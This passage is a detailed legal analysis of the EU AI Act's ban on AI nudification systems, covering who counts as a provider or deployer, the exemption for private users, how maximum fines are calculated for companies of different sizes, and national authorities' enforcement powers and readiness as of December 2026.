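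The Microsoft example shows that a company can be a provider without having trained the model. However, "provider" covers suppliers of both systems and general-purpose models, and the ban applies only to systems. Recital 97 of the original Act lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, so a reseller that passes requests to a model and returns its output unchanged may be supplying only model access. If it adds its own instructions, filters or editing functions, it looks much more like the provider of a system.

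A nudification business can use such access to open a new service in an afternoon. It registers a website or chatbot, names it and forwards each customer's photograph to another company's generator. The business is the provider of the resulting system, even though it wrote very little of the software. If the generator is itself a finished nudification tool, both companies can be liable, each for the system it supplies.

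A company that only rebrands an existing app is slightly harder to fit into Article 3(3), which requires a provider to develop a system or have it developed. Someone who commissions an app from a contractor and sells it under their own name clearly qualifies, but someone who licenses a ready-made app could argue that they neither developed nor ordered it. For high-risk systems, Article 25 treats a company that puts its name on another's system as the provider, but it doesn't mention prohibited systems. An authority would still have good arguments against the company, because the rebranded app is a new product on the market and Article 5(1) forbids its supply without naming a particular role.

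Article 25 also covers companies that substantially modify a high-risk system, but again there is no equivalent for banned systems. A company that removes the filters from a lawful image editor and sells the result under its own name has developed a system in the ordinary sense, so Article 3(3) should be enough to cover it. The original maker's liability depends on whether its safeguards were adequate and how much technical work it took to remove them. If a single setting could switch off the filters, both companies might be in breach.

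### Platforms that run a generator and platforms that carry one

A platform's own chatbot, such as X's Grok, differs from an app the platform lists because the system that produces the picture when a user asks it to undress someone belongs to the platform or its corporate group. The company that supplies the chatbot under its name is the provider and has to meet the safeguards test.

A platform might also count as a deployer of the chatbot, since it uses the system to answer people on its own service. That would rarely help an authority hold it liable, because a deployer's liability depends on its purpose, and a social network will say it wanted to offer a general assistant.

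Some platforms build in a generator from an unrelated company. If the platform presents the function as its own, it is probably the provider of that function, and its supplier may be the provider of a separate system or only of a model. If users can clearly see that they are using the supplier's product under the supplier's name, the platform looks more like a distributor. The two companies can agree by contract who bears the cost of a fine, but they can't change the roles defined in Article 3.

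When a platform shows an advertisement for a nudification app, the advertiser is liable as the provider, since the platform does not supply the app. A company can be a platform in one case and a provider in another. The European Commission's DSA request to Meta, for example, concerns Meta's role in carrying other people's apps and content. If Meta's own AI assistant produced the fakes, the question would be whether Meta had breached the ban as a provider.

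Pages that only link to a nudification app, such as the "gateway" pages in Shultz and colleagues' audit, are usually outside the ban as well, because linking to an AI system is not supplying it. The ban does apply if the page embeds the tool under the site's own name, so that visitors can upload a photograph without leaving the site.

Payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars help these services earn money without supplying any AI. They are neither providers nor deployers of the app when they offer it ordinary services. The ban does not impose due-diligence duties on them or on app stores, but Shultz and colleagues want such duties introduced, partly through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law.

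### Private users

A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph almost certainly does not breach the ban. Article 5(1a), as quoted by Jarovsky, prohibits use of these systems only where "the deployer" uses them for the banned purpose, and private users are not deployers under Article 3(4). Article 2(10) also exempts people using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations. The European Parliament and Council would have had to amend Articles 3(4) and 2(10) to reach private users, but they left both unchanged when they added the ban.

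Several accounts, however, give the impression that the ban also covers private users. Alexandersson writes that private individuals, too, may no longer use AI tools to create intimate material of others without consent. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as targeting both companies and users who create such content. Even the Commission's press release of 2 December states that these systems cannot be "used in the EU", and does not mention private use. The confusion may arise because Article 5(1) prohibits "the use" of a system without specifying by whom.

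The legislators are very unlikely to have intended Article 5(1) to cover every user, with Article 5(1a) merely giving deployers an extra condition in their favour, although the wording could support that argument. On that reading, a private person who accidentally generated a nude would breach the ban, while a company that did the same would not.

A better argument relies on the word "purely" in Article 2(10). In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in data protection law did not cover a woman who published information about her colleagues on the open internet. By analogy, someone who makes a fake nude to post it publicly might not be acting in a purely personal way. But Article 3(4) does not contain the word "purely", and the ban concerns the use of the tool, not the later publication. Without a clearer text, an authority would be unwise to fine a private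 person on this basis.

The exemption does not cover professional activity. The man in Vienna becomes a deployer if he regularly makes fakes for paying customers, even if he works from his bedroom and has no registered business. A journalist or freelance designer who makes one for work is also a deployer. An employee who secretly uses the office image generator on a colleague's photograph is probably acting privately. The employer is the generator's deployer for ordinary work, but it has not used the system to make banned material unless it ordered or adopted what the employee did.

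It is less certain whether people who build their own tools can be held liable. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", and the exemption in Article 2(10) protects only deployers, not providers. On a literal reading, someone who builds a nudification program at home and uses it there could therefore be a provider. But a provider must also put the system into service under their own name or trademark, which makes little sense for a program that nobody else sees. A court would probably regard this as private use.

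The Commission could clarify its view of these cases in its final guidelines, but they cannot make someone a deployer if Article 3(4) excludes that person. For now, a victim of a private user has to rely mainly on national criminal and civil law to act against that user. The company behind the app can still be liable as a provider, even if all its customers are private individuals.

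## How large a fine can be

For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is whichever is lower, so an app maker with a turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €280,000 rather than €35 million. The European Commission's press release of 2 December gives both figures but does not mention the SME rule.

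### The limits for different companies

Article 99(3) of the AI Act caps the fine at €35 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For a large company, the cap is therefore €35 million up to a turnover of €500 million, and 7% of turnover above that.

Article 99(6) reverses the rule for SMEs. The Digital Omnibus on AI added a narrower version, Article 99(6a), for small mid-caps, the size class just above SMEs. In the consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke, Article 99(6) applies to "each fine referred to in this Article", while Article 99(6a) applies only to the fines in paragraphs 4 and 5, which cover other breaches of the Act and false information given to authorities. Fines for breaching the ban come under paragraph 3, so a small mid-cap has the same limit as a large company.

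| Company | Worldwide turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €4 million | €280,000 | €280,000 |
| SME | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €500 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Large group | €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €1.4 billion |

When a company with a turnover of €50 million outgrows the SME class, the limit rises tenfold to €35 million, or 70% of its annual turnover. As a small mid-cap, it would face a much lower limit if it had only failed to mark its pictures as AI-generated. Under Article 99(4), a small mid-cap's limit for that breach is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. With a turnover of €100 million, it would face at most €3 million for unmarked pictures and €35 million for breaching the ban.

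A person can also be an undertaking, because in EU law the word generally covers anyone who carries on an economic activity. A man who earns €5,000 a year by making fake nudes for paying customers is a very small enterprise, so the AI Act limits his fine to €350. A political party that makes a fake nude of an opponent is probably not an undertaking. In that case, the percentage would not apply and the limit would be €35 million, although a fine anywhere near that would be disproportionate for almost any party.

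### Size classes and linked companies

The AI Act takes its size classes from two Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total (roughly, the value of its assets) of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. A company that crosses a threshold normally changes class only after staying across it for two years in a row.

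A company can qualify as an SME through its balance sheet, so an SME's turnover can be higher than €50 million. A company with 100 employees, few assets and a turnover of €80 million is still an SME, and its maximum fine is €5.6 million.

A large company can't qualify as an SME by moving its app into a small subsidiary. Under the recommendation on SMEs, two companies are linked if one controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes, and each must add all of the other's employees, turnover and assets to its own. If one company holds at least 25% of another without controlling it, they are partners, and each adds a share of the other's figures in proportion to the holding. Smaller holdings don't count. Venture capital funds, universities and some other investors can hold 25% or more without becoming partners, if they don't control the company.

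Suppose a Lisbon app company has 12 employees and a turnover of €4 million. A media group with 2,000 employees and a turnover of €400 million buys 30% of it. For the size test, the app company counts as having 612 employees (12 plus 30% of 2,000) and a turnover of €124 million, which makes it a small mid-cap. Once the change of class takes effect, the limit on its fine rises from €280,000 to €35 million, even though it sells no more than before.

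The AI Act defines an SME by reference to Article 2 of the recommendation's annex, which contains the thresholds, but the rules on partner and linked companies are in later articles. A subsidiary could therefore argue that only its own figures count. This is unlikely to succeed, because recital 6 refers to the definition in the annex as a whole, and the thresholds would mean little if a group could divide itself into small companies.

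### Whose turnover counts, and in which year

Once an authority knows the size class, it must calculate the turnover of the undertaking. The AI Act doesn't define "undertaking". In competition law, it means a whole economic unit, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice applied that meaning to the maximum fine under the GDPR, and it would probably do the same under the AI Act. On that reading, if a group with a turnover of €20 billion owns a subsidiary that earns €4 million from a nudification app, the limit would be €1.4 billion.

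A minority shareholder is normally not part of the undertaking. In the Lisbon example, the media group's 30% stake affects the company's size class but not the turnover used to calculate the percentage. Seven per cent of that turnover is still €280,000, but because the company is now a small mid-cap, its maximum fine is the higher figure, €35 million.

The words "preceding financial year" create a problem when fining new businesses. If someone sets up a company in March 2027 to sell a nudification app, its turnover for 2026 is zero. As an SME, the company faces a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of that turnover, whichever is lower. On a literal reading, the maximum is therefore zero, and an authority could not fine the company during 2027.

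An authority could probably solve this by delaying its decision on the fine. In competition law, the equivalent phrase refers to the year before the decision, not the year before the breach, so a decision in 2028 could use the turnover for 2027. The EU courts have also allowed the Commission to use a different year when the latest one did not reflect a company's normal business. In the meantime, the authority could still order the app's withdrawal from the market, since such an order doesn't depend on turnover.

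### How an authority decides the amount

Article 99(7) lists ten factors that an authority must consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. It contains no formula or starting amount. Because the ban is new, there are no earlier fines under it to use as a guide.

Harm is the first factor on the list. An authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the system was for, how many people were affected and how much damage they suffered. Evidence from victims can therefore increase the fine. A service's records may be the best evidence of the scale of the breach, if they show how many photographs customers uploaded.

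The company's conduct matters almost as much. One factor is its degree of responsibility, given the technical and organisational measures it took, so safeguards can reduce a provider's fine even if they failed to prevent a breach. An image generator that blocked most attempts but failed to block an obvious workaround should be fined less than one with no filters.

Another factor is whether the breach was intentional or negligent. The GDPR has a similar factor, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. If that also holds for the AI Act, a provider that could not have known about a weakness would escape a fine. This would rarely help providers, because a site that advertises nudification acts intentionally, and a provider whose system foreseeably makes fake nudes will find it hard to show that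 it was not negligent.

A company can reduce its fine by reporting the breach itself, cooperating with the authority and limiting the harm to victims, for example by deleting stored fakes. But Article 99(7) doesn't specify how large the reduction should be, whereas under the EU's cartel rules the first company to report a cartel can avoid a fine altogether. A provider that discovers a serious weakness in its own filters therefore has a clear reason to fix it but less reason to report it.

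The authority also considers the company's size, turnover and market share, and any money it made or saved through the breach. It takes account of fines from other market surveillance authorities for the same breach, and of fines for the same conduct under other laws, such as the GDPR or the DSA. Article 99 sets no combined limit for several fines, so an operator that sells its app in five countries has to rely on earlier fines being taken into account, and on the *ne bis in idem* rule against double punishment, to limit the total.

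Article 99(7) does not list previous breaches among the factors for setting a fine, although Article 100 does for EU institutions. An authority can still count them against a company, because Article 99(7) also lets it consider any other aggravating or mitigating factor.

These factors would affect the companies in the table very differently. A group with a turnover of €20 billion that repaired a weakness within days might be fined a small fraction of €1.4 billion, or only ordered to correct its system. A dedicated nudification site with thousands of victims would have almost no mitigating factors. In competition cases, the Commission first calculates an appropriate fine, then lowers it to the legal limit if it is higher. If authorities follow the same method here, many small nudification businesses will probably be fined the maximum.

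### Public bodies and EU institutions

The ban applies to public bodies, but under Article 99(8) each member state can allow full fines against them, set a lower limit or rule out fines altogether. The GDPR gives member states a similar choice, and Germany generally does not fine its public authorities for data protection breaches. A police force that used an AI system to make a fake nude of a suspect might therefore be fined in one country and not in another. It would be breaking the law in both, and an authority could still order it to stop.

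A company owned by a city or state is normally an undertaking if it sells goods or services. It often can't use the SME rule, because the recommendation that defines SMEs generally excludes companies in which public bodies control 25% or more of the capital or votes. A municipal media company with ten employees could therefore face the full limit of €35 million, unless national law protects it as a public body.

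Under separate rules, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies handle personal data, can fine them up to €1.5 million for breaching Article 5. The Supervisor has to consider the institution's annual budget, and the fine must not prevent the institution from working effectively. Such a fine would mainly embarrass the institution, because the money goes into the EU's general budget, which also finances the institutions.

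### Daily penalties and the recovery of costs

A fine punishes a breach that has already happened. In the cases it handles, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company does what it has been told to do. Under Article 75c(5), it can use them to make a company:

- submit to an investigation or inspection
- answer a formal request for information, or give full and correct answers during an inspection
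- take corrective action, or comply with a decision that it has breached the Act
- keep a commitment that the AI Office has made binding.

The maximum penalty for delay is 5% of average daily turnover per day, counted from a date the AI Office sets in its decision. A group with a turnover of €20 billion takes in about €54.8 million a day, so its limit is about €2.74 million a day. If it left a banned image function running for 30 days after that date, it could owe about €82 million. The total could reach €1 billion after a year and exceed the group's maximum fine of €1.4 billion after about 17 months. An SME with a turnover of €4 million would owe at most about €548 a day, or €200,000 a year.

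This limit is poorly drafted. It is set at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", a phrase taken from the DSA. The sensible reading in both laws is that "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income. The phrase could also mean 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day of delay, but then the group would owe €1 billion a day and lose a full year's turnover in 20 days. That can't be right, because the payments also have to be proportionate.

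Only the AI Office can impose these payments, but national authorities can impose something similar if their own law provides for it. Article 99(1) requires member states to set rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces this provision from the EU's official consolidated version.

The AI Office can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of supervising it and enforcing the Act against it, including staff and technical work. National authorities can do the same where their government has authorised it under the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. These costs don't depend on turnover, so for a business with a turnover of €1 million, whose maximum fine is €70,000, several months of technical investigation could cost more than the fine.

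Fines and periodic payments that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget, not to victims, who have to claim any compensation separately.

### Time limits

The AI Office has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach is continuing or repeated, the five years start when it ends. For example, if a company supplies a nudification app from January 2027 until March 2029, the AI Office has until March 2034 to fine it. Once the decision is final, the AI Office has another five years to enforce it. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules, called an implementing act, on what can interrupt these periods.

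A provider might argue that it placed its system on the market on a single day, so the five years run from launch even if the app stays on sale. This defence would be weak for an online service, because the operator keeps supplying it and can change its safeguards at any time. It would be stronger for a developer who released a program once and never updated it.

National law sets the time limits for national authorities, so they can differ from one country to another.

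### The unclear limit in AI Office cases

The 7% limit may not apply when the AI Office handles a case. The comparison in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* shows that the article is entirely new, and two statements in its fourth paragraph are hard to reconcile. The first allows the AI Office to impose penalties "in accordance with Article 99(3) to (7)", which includes the limit of €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. The second places the infringement of "any applicable provision" of the Act, which includes the ban, under Article 99(4), where the limit is €15 million or 3%.

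The choice between the two limits has large consequences:

| Company in an AI Office case | Maximum under Article 99(3) | Maximum under Article 99(4) |
|---|---|---|
| SME, €4 million turnover | €280,000 | €120,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €35 million | €3 million |
| Large group, €20 billion turnover | €1.4 billion | €600 million |

The small mid-cap gains most from the lower limit because Article 99(6a) would then apply to it.

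The literal wording supports a company that argues for the lower limit. "Any applicable provision" has no exception for Article 5, and the next words extend it to provisions "not listed in Article 99(4)". The company could add that Article 75c deals specifically with the AI Office and should therefore prevail over the general rules in Article 99. Recital 33 describes the new provisions as both specifying and constraining the AI Office's power to impose fines. Because penalties must be clear in advance, the company could also argue that any doubt should be resolved in its favour.

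The arguments for the higher limit are better. Article 99(3) covers only breaches of Article 5, so the reference to it in Article 75c(4) would have no purpose if the AI Office could never use it. Article 99(4) expressly excludes Article 5. The lower limit would also have the strange result that the largest platforms, whose AI systems the AI Office supervises, faced a lower maximum fine than large companies under national supervision.

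The legislators probably added "any applicable provision" to cover the duties that Article 99(4) leaves out, and overlooked that the words also cover the ban. Member states can set penalties for those duties in national law, but the AI Office has no national law to rely on. The European Commission's press release gives the figures of €35 million and 7% without distinguishing between national cases and those of the AI Office, which suggests that the Commission thinks the same maximum applies to both.

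Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. It can cancel, reduce or increase any fine that the AI Office imposes, and a large company would have good reason to ask it to apply the lower limit. The AI Office could avoid the dispute in an early case by keeping its fine below the lower limit. The limit is clear for a company that disobeys an AI Office order or breaks a binding commitment, because Article 75c(4) expressly places both under Article 99(4).

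### Do these fines deter small operators?

A large company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion over an image function that probably earns it a tiny fraction of that. It also has a known address, published accounts and a reputation to protect. Even a small chance of such a fine should persuade it to spend money on filters.

However, the limit weakens deterrence for the people who run the small, often offshore sites where Shultz and colleagues see most of the harm. Someone who cares only about money will break the law if the expected gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An SME's fine cannot exceed 7% of one year's turnover, so a business whose total profit from the app is more than that still makes money even if it is certain to be fined.

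Suppose a nudification site has a yearly turnover of €1 million and a yearly profit of €400,000, which is plausible for a business that mostly forwards photographs to someone else's image generator. After two years it has made €800,000 in profit, but its maximum fine is €70,000, about nine weeks' profit. If the operator thinks there is a one-in-five chance of being fined, the expected cost is €14,000. An authority has to consider the operator's profits when it sets the fine, but it can't exceed the maximum to take them away.

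Anonymity makes the problem worse. An authority has to know an operator's turnover to calculate 7% of it, and an operator who takes payment in cryptocurrency and keeps no accounts won't provide the figure. The authority could estimate turnover from the number of users and the prices, or refuse to treat a business as an SME until it proves its size, though the Act doesn't specify who has to prove this. An operator can also close one company and open another under a new name, although an authority that identified the person behind several companies could combine the companies' turnover. Collecting the fine from someone outside the EU is also difficult.

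Article 99(6) gives a small nudification business the same protection as a three-person start-up that makes an honest mistake with its filters. The start-up should not face a fine of €35 million, and many small developers might not release image tools at all if they risked one. Under Article 99(1), member states are also to consider the economic viability of SMEs when they impose penalties. These are good reasons to protect small companies, but they don't apply to a business whose only product is illegal, because there is no public interest in keeping it viable.

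The legislators could have denied the lower cap to providers whose systems are intended to make the banned material. They moved in that direction by excluding small mid-caps from the lower cap for breaches of Article 5, but they left the older rule for SMEs unchanged. As a result, the smallest businesses, which probably include most dedicated nudification services, face the lowest maximum fines.

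Recovering costs helps a little, and member states may be able to add measures such as confiscating profits. The greatest financial threat to a small operator is probably an order to take the app off the market. In the example above, closing the site would lose its operator €400,000 a year, almost six times the maximum fine. The strength of that threat depends on the authority's ability to keep the site closed.

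The Commission must evaluate parts of the AI Act by 2 August 2028, and Article 112 requires it to give specific attention to the fines that member states have imposed. The evaluation will be an early opportunity to reconsider the limit for SMEs.

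## National authorities: powers, procedure and readiness

A national market surveillance authority enforces the ban in its own country unless the case belongs to the AI Office. The AI Office supervises many of the best-known chatbots and image generators, so national authorities will probably deal mainly with dedicated nudification sites and apps. They also supervise most deployers. But when the ban began to apply, at least three member states had no authority in place to do this work.

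### Powers to investigate and intervene

Most of the authorities' powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general market surveillance law, which Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends to AI systems. Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020 lists the minimum powers that every member state must give its authorities.

| Power | Point in Article 14(4) | Use against a nudification service |
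|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, technical specifications and data | (a) | Obtain filter test results and records of reported misuse |
| Demand information about the supply chain | (b) | Find out whose model the app uses |
| Demand information needed to establish who owns a website | (c) | Identify the company behind a brand name |
| Inspect without notice and enter business premises | (d), (e) | Collect evidence at the provider's office |
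| Start an investigation on its own initiative | (f) | Act on a news report without waiting for a complaint |
| Order an operator to end a breach | (g) | Require working safeguards or the removal of a function |
| Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a product | (h) | Stop the supply of the app in that country |
| Impose penalties | (i) | Fine the provider or deployer |
| Acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them | (j) | Open an account, test the tool and examine its software |

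The power to use a cover identity is especially useful for investigating nudification services, because an official can sign up under an invented name, pay for credits, upload a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to the test and keep the result as evidence. Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows officials to do this remotely.

An authority can also use findings from outside groups. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator tested the ten nudification sites with the most visits from the EU, using a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person. No site refused the picture and five returned a nude for free, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party. Such a test can show that a site doesn't check for consent, but not that it has made a nude of a real person, because the person in the picture is invented.

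Article 74(12) and (13) of the AI Act give authorities full access to training data and source code only for high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and border control but not ordinary nudification apps. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* suggests broader access when it lists providers' documentation, data sets and source code among the things authorities can obtain. For ordinary nudification apps, an authority has to rely on its general power to demand technical information, which includes access to embedded software if the assessment requires it. This limit could matter for a general photo editor, because the training data help to show whether fake nudes were a foreseeable result, but it hardly matters for a site whose advertising reveals its purpose.

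Similarly, an authority can use its power to find out who owns a website only against economic operators, which for AI systems include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A web host or payment firm that supplies no AI does not clearly belong to this group, although it may be the only business that knows who owns the website.

Withdrawal stops further supply of a system, for example by ending new downloads of an app. Recall, under Article 3(16), means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The definition doesn't mention private users, so an authority might struggle to order a provider to disable copies on their phones. If the app sends each photograph to the provider's server, this problem doesn't arise, because switching off the server disables the app for everyone.

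As a last resort against a serious risk, authorities can also order the removal of online content or the blocking of a website.

### From suspicion to a national restriction

Article 79 sets out the procedure for AI systems that present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool that makes fake nudes of real people should easily qualify, because it threatens at least their privacy and dignity. Suppose the Slovenian authority suspects the Lisbon company's app, which is also sold in Slovenia.

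The authority must evaluate the app once it has "sufficient reason" to consider the app a risk. The evaluation covers all the AI Act's requirements, so it may also reveal that the app doesn't mark its pictures as AI-generated. The authority must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, such as children, and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, so this stage is the most likely to delay a case.

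Before issuing an order, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. It can skip this step in urgent cases, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. A site that produces new fakes every hour is a strong case for urgency. The order must state its exact grounds, how the company can challenge it, and the deadline for doing so.

If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the app within 15 working days at most. The provider of a photo editor with weak filters may be able to fix them in that time, but the operator of a service whose only purpose is nudification can comply only by closing it. The company must take corrective action throughout the EU, not just in Slovenia. It can still be fined for the breach even if it meets the deadline.

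If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must impose provisional measures in the Slovenian market, such as prohibiting the app. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notice identifies the app, its origin and its supply chain, describes the breach and the measures, and includes the company's arguments. It must also indicate whether the breach concerns Article 5, because the deadlines after notification are shorter for prohibited practices.

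### How one country's measure reaches the others

The other authorities and the Commission can object to the Slovenian measure. They have 30 days to do so for a prohibited practice, instead of the usual three months, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke.

| Stage | Prohibited practice | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chance to respond | At least 10 working days | At least 10 working days |
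| Corrective action | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Objections | 30 days from the notice | Three months from the notice |
| Commission decision, if there is a dispute | 60 days from the notice | Six months from the notice |

If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified after 30 days. If an authority objects, or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the Slovenian authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. The Commission has 60 days from the original notice to decide, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it only 30 days to evaluate the case.

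In an undisputed case, the company would have two weeks to respond and three weeks to correct the app. The measure would count as justified about nine weeks after the authority shared its findings. In a disputed case, the Commission's decision would be due after just under 14 weeks. These figures exclude the evaluation, public holidays and any delay in sending the notice.

Objections to a measure against a dedicated nudification site are unlikely. They are more likely for a general image generator, because authorities could reasonably disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. The Commission's decisions in such disputes could gradually clarify the standard for the whole EU.

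If the Commission finds the Slovenian measure justified, each of the other authorities must take its own restrictive measures without undue delay, because the finding does not automatically ban the app across the EU. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, Slovenia must withdraw it.

This system works best against companies that cooperate. A provider with an office and a reputation will probably correct its app everywhere after the first order. An anonymous operator who ignores an order from Slovenia will probably ignore orders from other countries too. In a country without an authority, nobody can take the matching measure.

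Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act doesn't give a cross-border company one lead authority. Slovenia can therefore act against the Lisbon app without waiting for Portugal. But to search an office in Lisbon, Slovenian officials would need help from the Portuguese authority, which they can request under the general market surveillance rules. Each country has a single point of contact for such cooperation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes it as the central contact for the AI Office and for authorities in other member states.

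The procedure extends measures against the system, but not fines, to other countries. If Slovenia fines the Lisbon company, another country that wants to fine it must open its own case. The company could also argue that it first placed the app on the EU market in Portugal, so any breach happened there. This argument would be weaker against an order to stop supplying the app in Slovenia, since Article 79 allows an authority to protect its own market regardless of where the app was first placed on the market.

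### National penalty laws

The maximum fine is the same across the EU, but under Article 99(1) each member state writes its own rules for imposing fines, including who can issue them and how a company can appeal. Member states had to notify the Commission of these rules by 2 August 2025, when the chapter on penalties began to apply.

Article 99(9) allows national courts or other bodies to impose the fines instead of the authorities where a country's legal system requires it, provided the effect is equivalent. The GDPR has a similar rule because of countries such as Denmark, where courts impose data protection fines as criminal penalties. In Ireland, a court must confirm a data protection fine even if the company doesn't appeal. Countries that use the same approach for the AI Act may take longer to issue fines, and a criminal court may demand stronger proof. Member states can also require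 an authority to get a court's approval before using some of its investigative powers.

The ban applies even in countries without a national enforcement law, because an EU regulation binds companies directly. A provider that supplies a nudification app in Austria has been breaking the law since 2 December 2026, even though no Austrian authority can fine it.

Suppose Austria adopts its penalty law in mid-2027 and then wants to fine the provider of a nudification app for the preceding months. The provider would object that Austria had no penalty rules at the time. The authority could reply that the AI Act already set the maximum fine, so the provider knew what it was risking. The provider's objection has some force, because Article 99 relies on national rules to put the fines into effect. If the app was still on sale after the new law took effect, the authority could avoid the dispute by limiting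 the fine to that later period.

### Which countries were ready

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's public list of single points of contact had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the Members' Research Service (2026) of the European Parliament. The Commission marked three of those entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

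However, the list understates progress because it leaves out Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had already named authorities. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires. The second kind approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Another 12 countries had made partial progress, and six had designated none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

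By the start of the ban, the number of countries without an authority had fallen to three. *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* (Cavalli, 2026) cites a Politico report that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had to name one and that 11 countries had named theirs only provisionally. The other 13 countries, fewer than half of the EU's members, had settled on an authority.

| Country | Authority | Legal position | As of |
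|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | AI Office of Ireland, with 15 sectoral authorities | In force | December 2026 |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Responsible since summer 2026 | December 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | In force | December 2026 |
| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services (AKOS), with others | In force since November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Spain | Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA), with others | Agency exists, but part of the law was still a draft | June 2026 |
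| France | Consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF), coordinating others | Draft law | June 2026 |
| Netherlands | Ten authorities, two of them coordinating | Draft law | June 2026 |
| Belgium | Telecoms regulator (BIPT) expected | Draft law awaiting a vote | December 2026 |
| Austria | None | No designation | December 2026 |

In September 2025, Ireland's government named about 15 authorities and described Ireland as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the AI Office of Ireland, founded five months before the ban, is responsible for enforcement and coordination. With so many authorities involved, it is less clear which would investigate a nudification app.

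The Irish authorities are more likely to deal with smaller providers and with companies that use other people's tools than with the largest cases. A case about an image function built into Facebook, for example, would go to the Commission's AI Office in Brussels. NewsIreland.EU expects the Irish office to play a leading role in enforcement because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, but this probably overstates its role in the largest cases.

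Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, still had no final legal mandate in June. The government had adopted a draft law in February, but both chambers of parliament had yet to pass it. The regulator has had the role since the summer, according to Köver, and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI tasks. The staff in these posts have to supervise the whole AI Act, not just the nudification ban.

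A Slovenian law has made AKOS, the communications regulator, the single point of contact and one of several market surveillance authorities. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the new prohibitions and their starting date for companies. The Commission's list still marked the Slovenian designation as pending in spring 2026, months after the law took effect, so the list probably lags behind national law.

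Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but in June the national law needed to complete the system was still a draft. France and the Netherlands were also working on draft laws. The French plan relies on existing authorities, coordinated by the DGCCRF, part of the economy ministry. The Dutch draft, published in April, names ten sectoral authorities, to be coordinated by the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. Any of the three may have completed its legislation since June, but Politico's count of provisional designations suggests that some had not.

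Austria is in the weakest position of the countries in the table. It had an advisory AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which the government planned in 2023 to turn into the supervisory authority. Sixteen months after the deadline, Austria still hadn't appointed it or any other body. In Die Grünen's *Schilling/Zorba/Grüne* (2026), the party's digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, blames disagreement within the government and argues that the preparatory work was already complete. The Greens are in opposition and belonged to the previous government, so they have reasons to present the delay this way, but Politico also reports that Austria has no authority in place.

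The office of Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, told The Brussels Times that BIPT would probably take on the role alongside sectoral bodies (*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Matz attributed the delay to the extra legal work of appointing several authorities. She had set money aside for BIPT's new duties, but parliament had not scheduled a vote on the draft law. Matz had supported adding the ban to the AI Act.

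The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to designate an authority, and these can end at the Court of Justice, but they usually take years. Until the three countries act, people there have to rely on the AI Office, on other laws such as the GDPR, and on authorities elsewhere in the EU. For example, an order from a German authority could help an Austrian victim because the provider must correct its system throughout the EU.

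### Independence and staffing

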